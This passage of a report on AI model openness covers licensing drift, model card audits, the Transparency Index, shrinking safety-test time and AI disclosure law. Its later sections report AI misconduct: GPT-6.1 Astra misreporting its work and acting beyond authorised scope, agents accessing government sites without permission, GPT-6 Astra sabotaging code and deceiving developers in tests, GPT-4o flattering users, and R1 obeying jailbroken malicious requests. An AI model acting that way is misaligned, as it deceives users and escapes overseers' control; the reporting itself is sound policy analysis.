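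Licences often become looser when models are adapted. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found different licences in 15% of them, or about 48,000. The changes were mostly from company licences and others that restrict use to more permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Children of Gemma models that carried a different licence most often had Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions.

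Putting a new licence label on a derivative model doesn't cancel the original terms. If the person who uploaded the derivative had no right to relax those terms, the next developer may break the original licence without knowing that it applies. Laufer and colleagues did not establish how many of the licence changes were violations. They attribute the changes to a preference for openness that outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

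More licence terms disappear when developers build applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.4% of application repositories kept the obligations of the specialised machine-learning licences on the models they used. Permissive licences also have conditions, such as passing on the licence text, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the complete text in only 4.2% of 4,077 models labelled as permissive. BLOOM's developers relied on a licence to prevent harmful uses. If most downstream developers never see such terms, a licence can do little more than support a lawsuit afterwards. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) therefore recommends adding a contract or restricting access to the files when compliance is necessary.

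Documentation also shrinks, and on average a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which fine-tuning software often inserts. A short card is reasonable for a quantised copy if it links to a thorough card for the original. It is less suitable for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals and the parent's safety results may no longer hold.

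### Who makes the models that people download

Models made by companies accounted for 69% of downloads until 2022 and 37% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues, while the share for models by individual users with no listed affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and those from American developers 15.8%. Two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, together accounted for 14%.

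Intermediaries have emerged between the companies that train base models and the people who run them. Three groups that mainly repackage or quantise other developers' models accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. Many users therefore get a model from someone who neither trained it nor tested its safety, and the first model card they see is the intermediary's.

Information about training data became scarcer over the same period. Longpre and colleagues used trained annotators to examine 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Models whose training data was both disclosed and available fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to just under 40% in 2025. The fall may reflect a change in which models people download rather than greater secrecy among individual developers. In 2022 people mostly downloaded small models for classifying text and images,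 such as BERT. Many have since moved to large generative models, whose makers have stronger commercial and legal reasons not to disclose their training data.

### Audits of model cards

Three large audits measured how often developers fill in the parts of a model card that deal with testing and risk.

| Audit | Models examined | Method | Evaluation | Limitations or risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What's documented in AI?* | 32,111 with a card, October 2022 | Keyword search for each section | 15.4% | 17.4% |
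| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 ready to use, June 2024 | Hugging Face's scanner, ignoring empty templates | 15.9% | 2.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Automatic extraction into a standard form | Not compared here | 16.7% limitations, 9.8% safety risks |

The three audits measured different things, so the last column does not show a trend. The 2022 audit considered only the 43% of models that had a card. The second, *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024), also included models without a card if people could readily use them. It found a heading for risks in 21.6% of the models, but most of those sections were blank or held a stock phrase such as "More information needed". Excluding these left only 2.2% of the models. An audit that only counts headings could therefore badly overstate how much developers disclose.

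In 2026, the extraction tool found a licence for 73% of the 97,940 models and a named dataset for 39%. These figures cover the more popular models, which tend to have better model cards, and they depend on how well the tool works. Two of the fields it looks for were empty for every model, which suggests that the tool or the form partly explains the low scores.

Popular models were much better documented than average in the 2022 audit too. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, and among the 100 most downloaded models, 47% described an evaluation and 39% described limitations, so a typical user is more likely to see a useful card than the averages imply. Still, most models in this group had no section on limitations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar gap in a smaller sample of 100 cards, where more than 90% described the model's design and test scores but few discussed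 safety or bias in any depth.

Lack of time only partly explains missing documentation. For the 2022 audit's experiment on downloads, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, taking an average of 40 minutes each. The employee lacked the original developers' knowledge, so some facts would have been unavailable, but 40 minutes is little compared with the work of training a model.

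Competition may also help explain why developers leave risks undocumented. Chakraborti and colleagues studied 789 models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, which ranked language models by their scores on six tests. A model one standard deviation more accurate than another had 53% lower odds of documenting its risks, after the researchers allowed for size, popularity and other differences. In the larger sample of about 7,000 models from which these came, however, models with a documented evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of documenting risks. Competing for the highest score seems to reward testing but not disclosing risks. Both results are correlations, and the leaderboard attracted many hobbyists, so they are weak evidence of how the largest companies behave.

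### DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. The company started from its V3 base model and used reinforcement learning, with automatic checks of mathematics and programming answers, to train R1 to reason at length before answering. It released the weights under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed others to distil the model. A paper described the method in some detail, but DeepSeek kept the training data private.

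The same release included six smaller models. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with solutions generated by R1. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A Qwen model of the same size solved 47.0% after DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues had found that broad imitation of ChatGPT transferred mostly style, but DeepSeek's distillation transferred skill, using carefully selected solutions and a stronger base model.

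The January paper said little about safety. It noted that rewarding harmless answers made R1 refuse more questions on one Chinese test, but it reported no tests of dangerous abilities. DeepSeek added a safety assessment when *Nature* published a revised version in September 2025. That month CAISI reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

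By then R1 was already the most downloaded of the models created in the preceding year, with 2.8% of their downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. The safety assessment came out eight months after the weights, too late to inform most of the people who had adopted the model. The review at *Nature* led DeepSeek to disclose more, which shows that an outside body can improve documentation when it offers something the developer wants, but journals are too slow to do this before a release.

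### Disputes over distillation

Within days of R1's release, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation from its models and that it suspected DeepSeek. Such distillation would have broken OpenAI's terms. OpenAI did not publish the evidence. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model, trained on web pages, would have taken in any AI-written text they already contained.

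Outsiders can't settle the question because they have neither DeepSeek's training data nor OpenAI's customer records. Comparing the two models' weights wouldn't help, since a distilled model doesn't contain its teacher's weights. The most direct evidence would be a complete account of the training data, which is the part of the documentation developers most often withhold.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot. For comparison, DeepSeek had trained all six of its distilled models on only 800,000 examples. This many exchanges could plausibly improve a competitor's model, but the number alone doesn't show how much any model learned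 from them.

Anthropic also argued that models made this way may lack the original's safeguards. The concern is fair because a student model trained mainly on solutions to difficult problems has few refusals to imitate. It also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest in preventing cheap copies. The disputes give closed developers a reason to reveal less about how their models reason, and developers who have distilled from those models a reason to say less about their data.

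### Kimi K3, from announcement to weights

Moonshot AI announced K3 in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model at the time. It is divided into 896 small specialist networks, only 16 of which process any one token. Moonshot made K3 available immediately through its own apps and API, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The announcement emphasized programming most, from speeding up code for AI processors to building video games.

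The interval gave government testers time to assess the model. On 23 July the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included a test of building complete attacks from known software flaws. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3's overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 had come three weeks after that model's weights were released, whereas the public had an independent result for K3 four days before its release became irreversible. Four days is very little time to act on an alarming result, and Moonshot would not have been obliged to wait if there had been one.

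Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on schedule with a technical report. It also published some of the software it built to train and run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot kept the training datasets private and described only how it collected them. Outsiders can study K3 and reuse much of its engineering, but they can't check the data for leaked test questions or another company's outputs.

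Very few people can run K3 on their own hardware, so most will use it through a hosting company. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Just holding the weights in memory would take 20 processors with 80 gigabytes each.

By October Moonshot was paying more attention to misuse, and it had removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training, including the reinforcement-learning exercises. The week before Moonshot announced this, China proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware and finding software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The filtering must have begun well before that proposal, but Moonshot may have expected such rules.

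### How far open models are behind, and who uses them

Mozilla's September 2026 report gives two estimates of the gap between the best open-weight and closed models. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, puts the gap at about four months on average. Mozilla's own estimate, based on data from the evaluator METR, is 4.4 months. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need.

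Mozilla also converts the delay into a difference in ability. If the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, a lead of 4.4 months is worth a factor of

2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the best open one can therefore manage tasks of about 7 hours. Mozilla estimated that the length of task open models can manage was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If that continued, the gap would close. But both rates come from a simplified calculation on a small number of models, and closed developers keep some of their strongest models private.

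The average hides large differences between tasks. On a test of command-line work, K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On professional office work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a very long text, a leading closed model scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%. Developers ran most of these tests on their own models.

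In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, conducted with the research company SlashData, half of the respondents used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, meaning use in a finished product or service. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, blames a lack of good tools more than any weakness in the models.

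| Difficulty with open models | Share of 1,411 developers |
|---|---|
| Cost of hardware or computing | 27% |
| Security, privacy or legal compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment and hosting | 23% |
| Evaluating or comparing models | 18% |
| Poor documentation or learning materials | 17% |
| Performance not good enough | 17% |

Documentation comes near the bottom of this list. This may help explain why so many model cards still contain little information, because a publisher who neglects them loses few users. But the survey may understate the problem. Developers who struggle to compare models or satisfy a compliance department often lack facts that a good model card would contain, and a developer who never learns of a base model's hidden bias can't report it as a difficulty.

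### What the platform can police

Hugging Face can remove a repository or attach conditions to it. Its moderators or the developers themselves can mark a model as not suitable for all audiences. Chakraborti and colleagues found this label on models trained to produce sexual content, among others. Developers can also "gate" a model so that users must accept conditions, and sometimes give their details, before downloading it. Gated models, including Meta's Llama series, accounted for 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Gating applies only to the original repository, so anyone who has been granted access can upload an ungated derivative.

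Hugging Face has been more active in checking test scores than safety claims. Its staff reran tests to confirm leaderboard results, and users could report models that had trained on the test questions. Competitors had a reason to look for cheating because a high ranking was valuable, but nobody gains in the same way from exposing an empty risks section in a model card. Hugging Face has built a scanner that detects such sections, but it still allows developers to publish a model without a card.

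Missing parent labels make policing derivatives even harder. If researchers find a serious fault in a base model, or Hugging Face removes one, the platform has no complete list of the models built on it. Hugging Face has asked volunteers to add the missing labels by hand. *modelDNA* offers an automatic method that samples a model's weights and compares them with those of known base models, since fine-tuning usually leaves many weights close to their original values. For some merged models, the method can also estimate how much each parent contributed. Its makers consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so the tool reports a probability and states what the evidence can't establish.

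## Testing time and safety reports at the leading developers, 2023–2026

Most people who upload derivative models to Hugging Face have little time or money for safety tests. The companies that train the strongest models have far more of both, so gaps in their documentation need a different explanation. Since 2023, these companies have usually described how their models behave in much more detail than how they made them. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 is the best-known early example.

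### GPT-4's report and its system card

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reveals little about how the company built the model. It describes GPT-4 as a transformer that OpenAI pretrained on public and licensed data and then trained on human preferences. It omits the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the training method and the dataset's make-up, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. OpenAI had published most of these details about GPT-3 in 2020.

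Outsiders can't tell how much weight OpenAI gave to each reason, as with its decision to sell GPT-3 through an API. Safety is a plausible reason for withholding training methods, which could help a careless competitor catch up. It is a weaker reason for withholding a general description of the data, which would help downstream developers and be of little use to a criminal.

OpenAI was more open about the dangers. It published the report with a system card, a safety document much longer than the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed for a model card. The card described harmful things GPT-4 could do before safety training, attempts by more than 50 outside specialists to misuse it, and the faults that remained. OpenAI also committed to independent auditing. Anthropic, Google and others later published their own safety reports, though nothing yet required them to do so for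 every model or by any particular date.

### Promises without deadlines

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases", according to a summary by SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy. The reports would cover each model's abilities, limits, suitable uses and risks to society. The companies also promised to have their own staff and outsiders try to misuse each major new model, which is called red-teaming.

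The original commitments, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, applied only to models more powerful overall than any "currently released", including GPT-4 and Claude 2. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) explains that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House instead compared each new model with the signatory's own most advanced one.

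Neither version makes clear whether the point of comparison changes over time. If the July text refers to the models of July 2023, it covers nearly every major release since, because almost all are stronger than GPT-4. If "currently" means the day of each new release, a company has to report only on a model stronger than every existing one, and it can release a slightly weaker model to millions of people without a report. The promise also had no deadline. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* noted that the commitments called for outside oversight without naming who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

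A second set of promises followed in May 2024 at an international summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including some from China and the Middle East, agreed to be open about their approach to safety. According to the UK government, a co-host, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks. Companies that hadn't yet published a safety framework, explaining how they would measure the risks of their strongest models, would do so before the next summit (the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Each company would still decide which risks were too high.

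Companies kept some of their White House promises better than others. The evidence was weakest for the promise to protect unreleased weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had signed by then had published nothing about how they did this. A year later, 8 of 13 leading developers had described their measures. The two groups overlap only partly, but companies released some of the new information because researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities asked for it in an annual survey, the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

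### How the Transparency Index awards points

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 questions about their most important foundation model, meaning a large pretrained model that people adapt to many uses. A company earns a point for each question it answers publicly in enough detail. Of the 100 questions, 34 cover the data, computation and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release. For example, one question asks for the five largest sources of licensed data, and another asks whether the company tested the model's risks before release and published the results at the same time as the model.

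The 2025 survey took about a year. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven of them submitted reports. The researchers wrote reports for six others from public information, with help from an AI agent that searched for material they had missed. Two people separately scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies could dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points, so a company's total depends partly on how much effort it puts into answering.

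The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The table gives the 2025 scores and the points each company earned on the five questions about risk. A company counts as serving businesses if it offers only an API, consumers if it offers only a mobile app, and both if it offers an API and an app.

| Company | Customers | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Risk points, out of 5 |
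|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | 95 | +31 | 5 |
| Writer | Businesses | 72 | +16 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | 66 | Down by less than 10 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Both | 46 | −5 | 3 |
| Google | Both | 41 | −6 | 1 |
| Amazon | Businesses | 39 | −2 | 2 |
| OpenAI | Both | 35 | −14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | Both | 32 | Not scored in 2024 | 1 |
| Meta | Consumers | 31 | −29 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Both | 26 | Not scored in 2024 | 0 |
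| Mistral | Both | 18 | −37 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Consumers | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | 0 |
| xAI | Both | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | 0 |

Companies that serve only businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two that serve only consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, and so asks harder questions than someone using a chatbot. But Amazon scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee openness. One company that declined to take part argued that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for developers that focus on businesses, although the three highest scorers are in that group.

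Companies revealed least about their training data. On average they earned 15% of the points for disclosing basic facts such as the data's size and languages, and eight of the 13 earned none. They also earned few points for describing how people used their models (25%), how much computation the models had needed (26%) and what effects the models had after release (29%). None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't rule out that leaked questions raised the scores.

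Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities at release. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of its risks at release, and only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat the risk tests. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, because good ability scores help sell a model and bad risk results could help someone sue its maker. This fits what Chakraborti and colleagues found on Hugging Face's leaderboard.

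### How much of the 2025 fall is real

The average fell by 17 points in a year, but the researchers had also rewritten the survey. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some points became harder to earn. In 2024 a company could get one for clearly describing several of a model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

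The set of companies scored also changed. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 points, and without them the 2025 average would have been 49. For the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by about 6 points, roughly a third of the headline drop. Seven of the nine scored lower, while IBM and Writer scored much higher on the harder questions.

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others 25, partly because a company can reveal facts that no outsider could find. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so that change may explain some of their lost points. Meta and OpenAI wrote their own in both years, so their falls of 29 and 14 points are better evidence of a change in behaviour.

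The most direct evidence of declining transparency is that companies stopped releasing information they used to publish. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure a year later. Meta at first reported the type and number of its processors, then only the type and the total hours. Mistral's main model in 2024 had public weights, but the one scored in 2025 was available only through the company's servers.

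The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, which is consistent with competition leaving less time for documentation.

So openness did fall at several important companies, but by much less than the headline suggests. The index doesn't show whether those companies also tested their models less, because it awards points for disclosure, not for safe conduct. A company can sometimes earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it. OpenAI's low total reflects secrecy about how it builds models more than silence about safety. It earned at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computation and other resources, but 3 of 5 for risks and 4 of 5 for safeguards. Meta's case is more worrying because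 it lost 13 of its 29 points in the part of the survey that covers abilities, risks and safeguards, and earned nothing in 2025 for describing how it had reduced the model's risks.

### Shorter tests and missing reports in 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The sources blamed pressure to release models quickly, and said that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

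OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It said the versions it tested were essentially identical to the ones it released. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

A short test matters most when a fault is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 long tasks. The chance that testers see no problem in n tasks is

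0.999ⁿ

With time for 300 tasks, testers have a 74% chance of missing the fault. With 3,000 tasks, the chance falls to 5%. A program can run thousands of tests overnight, so OpenAI had a fair point that days of automated testing can replace months of work by hand. But somebody has to think of a danger before writing an automated test for it. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work. For faults of that kind, shorter testing probably does reduce safety.

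The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, called this a retreat from the promise to the White House. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable available, and so didn't need a separate card. This reply assumes that the commitments compare a new model with the best available when it is released. GPT-4.1 was plainly stronger than GPT-4, so the commitments cover it if they refer to the models of 2023. In May OpenAI began publishing some safety scores, including GPT-4.1's, on a web page that it could update between system cards.

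OpenAI's reasoning makes some sense for dangerous abilities, because a weaker model is unlikely to help with a biological weapon if a stronger one can't. It makes less sense for faults of behaviour, because even a revision of a familiar model can introduce a serious one. In late April an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, made it flatter users and agree with them too much. OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem, and the company withdrew the update within days. Transformer suggests that outside experts might have noticed it, though nobody can know that.

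Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It told critics that the first version was experimental and that it had tested the model before release. Google had also called Bard an experiment in 2023. The label may be accurate, but it doesn't reduce the risk to people already using the product. Some people defended Google by saying the White House commitments didn't require a report on the day of release. Transformer replied that for several weeks the public couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

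xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, waited longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. It published no results until a model card in late August, about six weeks after the release.

Google and xAI both said they had tested their models and were only late in publishing the results. If that is true, the delay did less harm than releasing untested models would have, though customers had to decide whether to use the models before seeing the results. Outsiders could not check the companies' claim in the meantime.

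OpenAI also revised its safety framework in April 2025 to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar provision since 2024.

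The argument for the clause is based on marginal risk, since strict safeguards prevent less harm when criminals can already use an equally capable model without them. The danger, as in the race models, is that the least careful company then sets the standard for the rest. The condition about overall risk doesn't fully prevent this, because small increases can still add up. But a company that announces an exception gives outsiders a chance to object, whereas a company without such a clause might relax its safeguards without telling anyone.

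### Longer reports in 2026

By 2026 the largest developers were releasing models more often and publishing a great deal about many of them. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns developers' reports on their models into trading cards, covers 28 models from nine developers. OpenAI has nine entries, from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about one every two months. Anthropic has seven from April to September 2026 alone, and xAI has one, for Grok 4.6.

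At this rate, a six-month test like GPT-4's would not fit between two releases. However, consecutive versions usually differ less than GPT-4 did from its predecessor, and testers can reuse much of their earlier work. The pace quickened in September, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early in the month and two related models, Sol and Luna, about two weeks later, and planned the next Astra for October.

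The Free Systems site has no separate entries for Sol or Luna and doesn't include Z.AI or Alibaba. The missing models may still have safety reports, since the site is selective and one report can cover several models. The collection therefore can't be used to work out what share of releases came with a report. California has since required the largest developers to do some of this reporting, and critics have already alleged violations.

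Free Systems puts GPT-6 Astra's card at 28,000 words. At 250 words a minute, it would take almost two hours to read, a long time for a developer comparing five models. The length is justified because a model that can browse the web, write software and work alone for hours needs many tests.

A report's length is still a poor measure of the developer's care. A developer can fill many pages with tests that the model passes and leave out the facts readers most need. The Transparency Index gives some evidence of this. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers had grown longer since 2023, partly because the researchers had asked for more detail, but the average score fell in 2025. OpenAI also published long system cards while it earned almost no points for describing its data and computation.

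A detailed card can also fail to establish how risky a model is. Before OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it tested the model's biological knowledge partly with multiple-choice questions. An independent analyst quoted by Transformer praised OpenAI for publishing the tests but could not tell from them whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Longer descriptions of the same tests would not have settled this. An experiment measuring how much the model helped amateurs with a realistic task could have provided stronger evidence, but such experiments cost more and take longer.

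More useful signs of care are whether the company published the report with the model, whether it tested the version it released, and whether outsiders could repeat the tests. The hardest sign to fake is a company changing what it does because of a bad test result.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. The model wrote better than earlier ones and could complete more difficult tasks without human help, but it did worse than its predecessor in two of OpenAI's safety tests.

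One problem was deception. GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls scope authorization. The model would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Each fault makes the other worse, because a user can't correct an unauthorised action that the model hides. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, she also said that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour.

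News reports differed on what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont described a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) and *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model. Both versions are partly right. GPT-6.1 Astra itself would not come out, but OpenAI intended to work on the faults and build later GPT-6 models from the same base model, as Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. OpenAI therefore gave up a launch and probably some post-training, but kept the results of its pretraining.

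The decision still had drawbacks for OpenAI, which announced it the day before its annual developer conference. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected some critics to see the announcement as publicity for a supposedly powerful product, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems, which OpenAI would have known. Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. It counts against the idea that competition always outweighs safety, since OpenAI had a more capable product almost ready and at least one strong competitor.

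The circumstances were unusual, though, and the same company might decide differently in a quieter month. The week before, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Another bad incident with a newly released model could have done serious damage, the kind of harm that the penalty in the earlier race calculation represents.

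Outsiders also cannot easily judge how strict OpenAI's standard was. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which the public had been using for several weeks. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers, posted comments disputing accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which might make its behaviour less alarming, but Robert Kirk of the institute replied that its reasoning was uncertain and that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

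OpenAI had therefore rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did worse than a model that itself had serious problems. A rule against releasing a worse model is useful, but it doesn't show that the previous model was safe enough to release. GPT-6 Astra's long system card was also no substitute for the institute's tests, whose results came out after the release.

Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that no private company should make it. The company with the best model on the market earns the most, and a careful developer can't stop a competitor from releasing something less safe. He wanted governments to assess new models and decide whether they were safe enough to release. The objection is strong because OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and could have released the model anyway. To do better, a government reviewer would need skilled testers and early access, and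 it would face political pressures too.

### More uneven, with losses at some leading companies

The evidence from 2023 to 2026 doesn't show that the leading developers became less careful in general. The average score of the six companies in all three editions of the Transparency Index rose by about 7 points between 2023 and 2025. But their order almost reversed. Meta and OpenAI went from the most open of the six to the least, while AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66 and Amazon from 12 to 39. Across all the companies in the index, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 42 points to 81. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the research team's own summary, also emphasises that the losses were unequal. New questions and new companies explain part of the wider gap, but not the reversal among the six.

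Practices also vary widely within companies. OpenAI gave some testers days instead of months and released GPT-4.1 without a system card, but it also ran the worst-case tests on gpt-oss and, in 2026, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies seem to take most care over their most capable models and over dangers already in the news, and less over models they consider minor or experimental. They have become more secretive about training data and computation, where disclosure could help competitors or people suing them.

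The strongest evidence of a real decline concerns the time available for testing. Several sources told the *Financial Times* that tests had become shorter, OpenAI confirmed this, and the pace of releases has since increased. Automation may have made up for much of the lost time. To find out, outsiders would need to know how many serious faults each company finds before and after release, but developers don't routinely publish those figures.

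## Disclosure required by law, 2024–2026

The companies that made promises to the White House in 2023 faced no deadlines and no penalties. The European Union, California and New York have since written some of the same promises into law. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for the makers of large models began a year later. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. None of the three requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. They mainly require developers to produce documentation, and they differ in who can read it.

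### What the AI Act asks of model developers

The Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is the organisation that develops the model, or pays someone else to develop it, and offers it in the EU under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere, and making the model available through an API, a download or a phone app counts as offering it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only play chess is outside the rules, however much computation it used. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, training the smallest Llama 2 model took 8.4 × 10²² operations, just below the threshold, while the 13-billion-parameter version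 took about 1.6 × 10²³. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be. Hugging Face holds nearly three million repositories, so the duties apply to very few published models.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out what each provider must prepare. The Commission's AI Office, named in the table, supervises these models.

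| What the provider prepares | Who it is for | Open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including architecture, training process, data, computing power and energy use | The AI Office, on request | Exempt |
| Information on intended tasks, usage rules, technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data | Companies that build the model into a product | Exempt |
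| A policy for complying with copyright law | The provider's own staff, who must follow it | Not exempt |
| A summary of the training content | The public | Not exempt |

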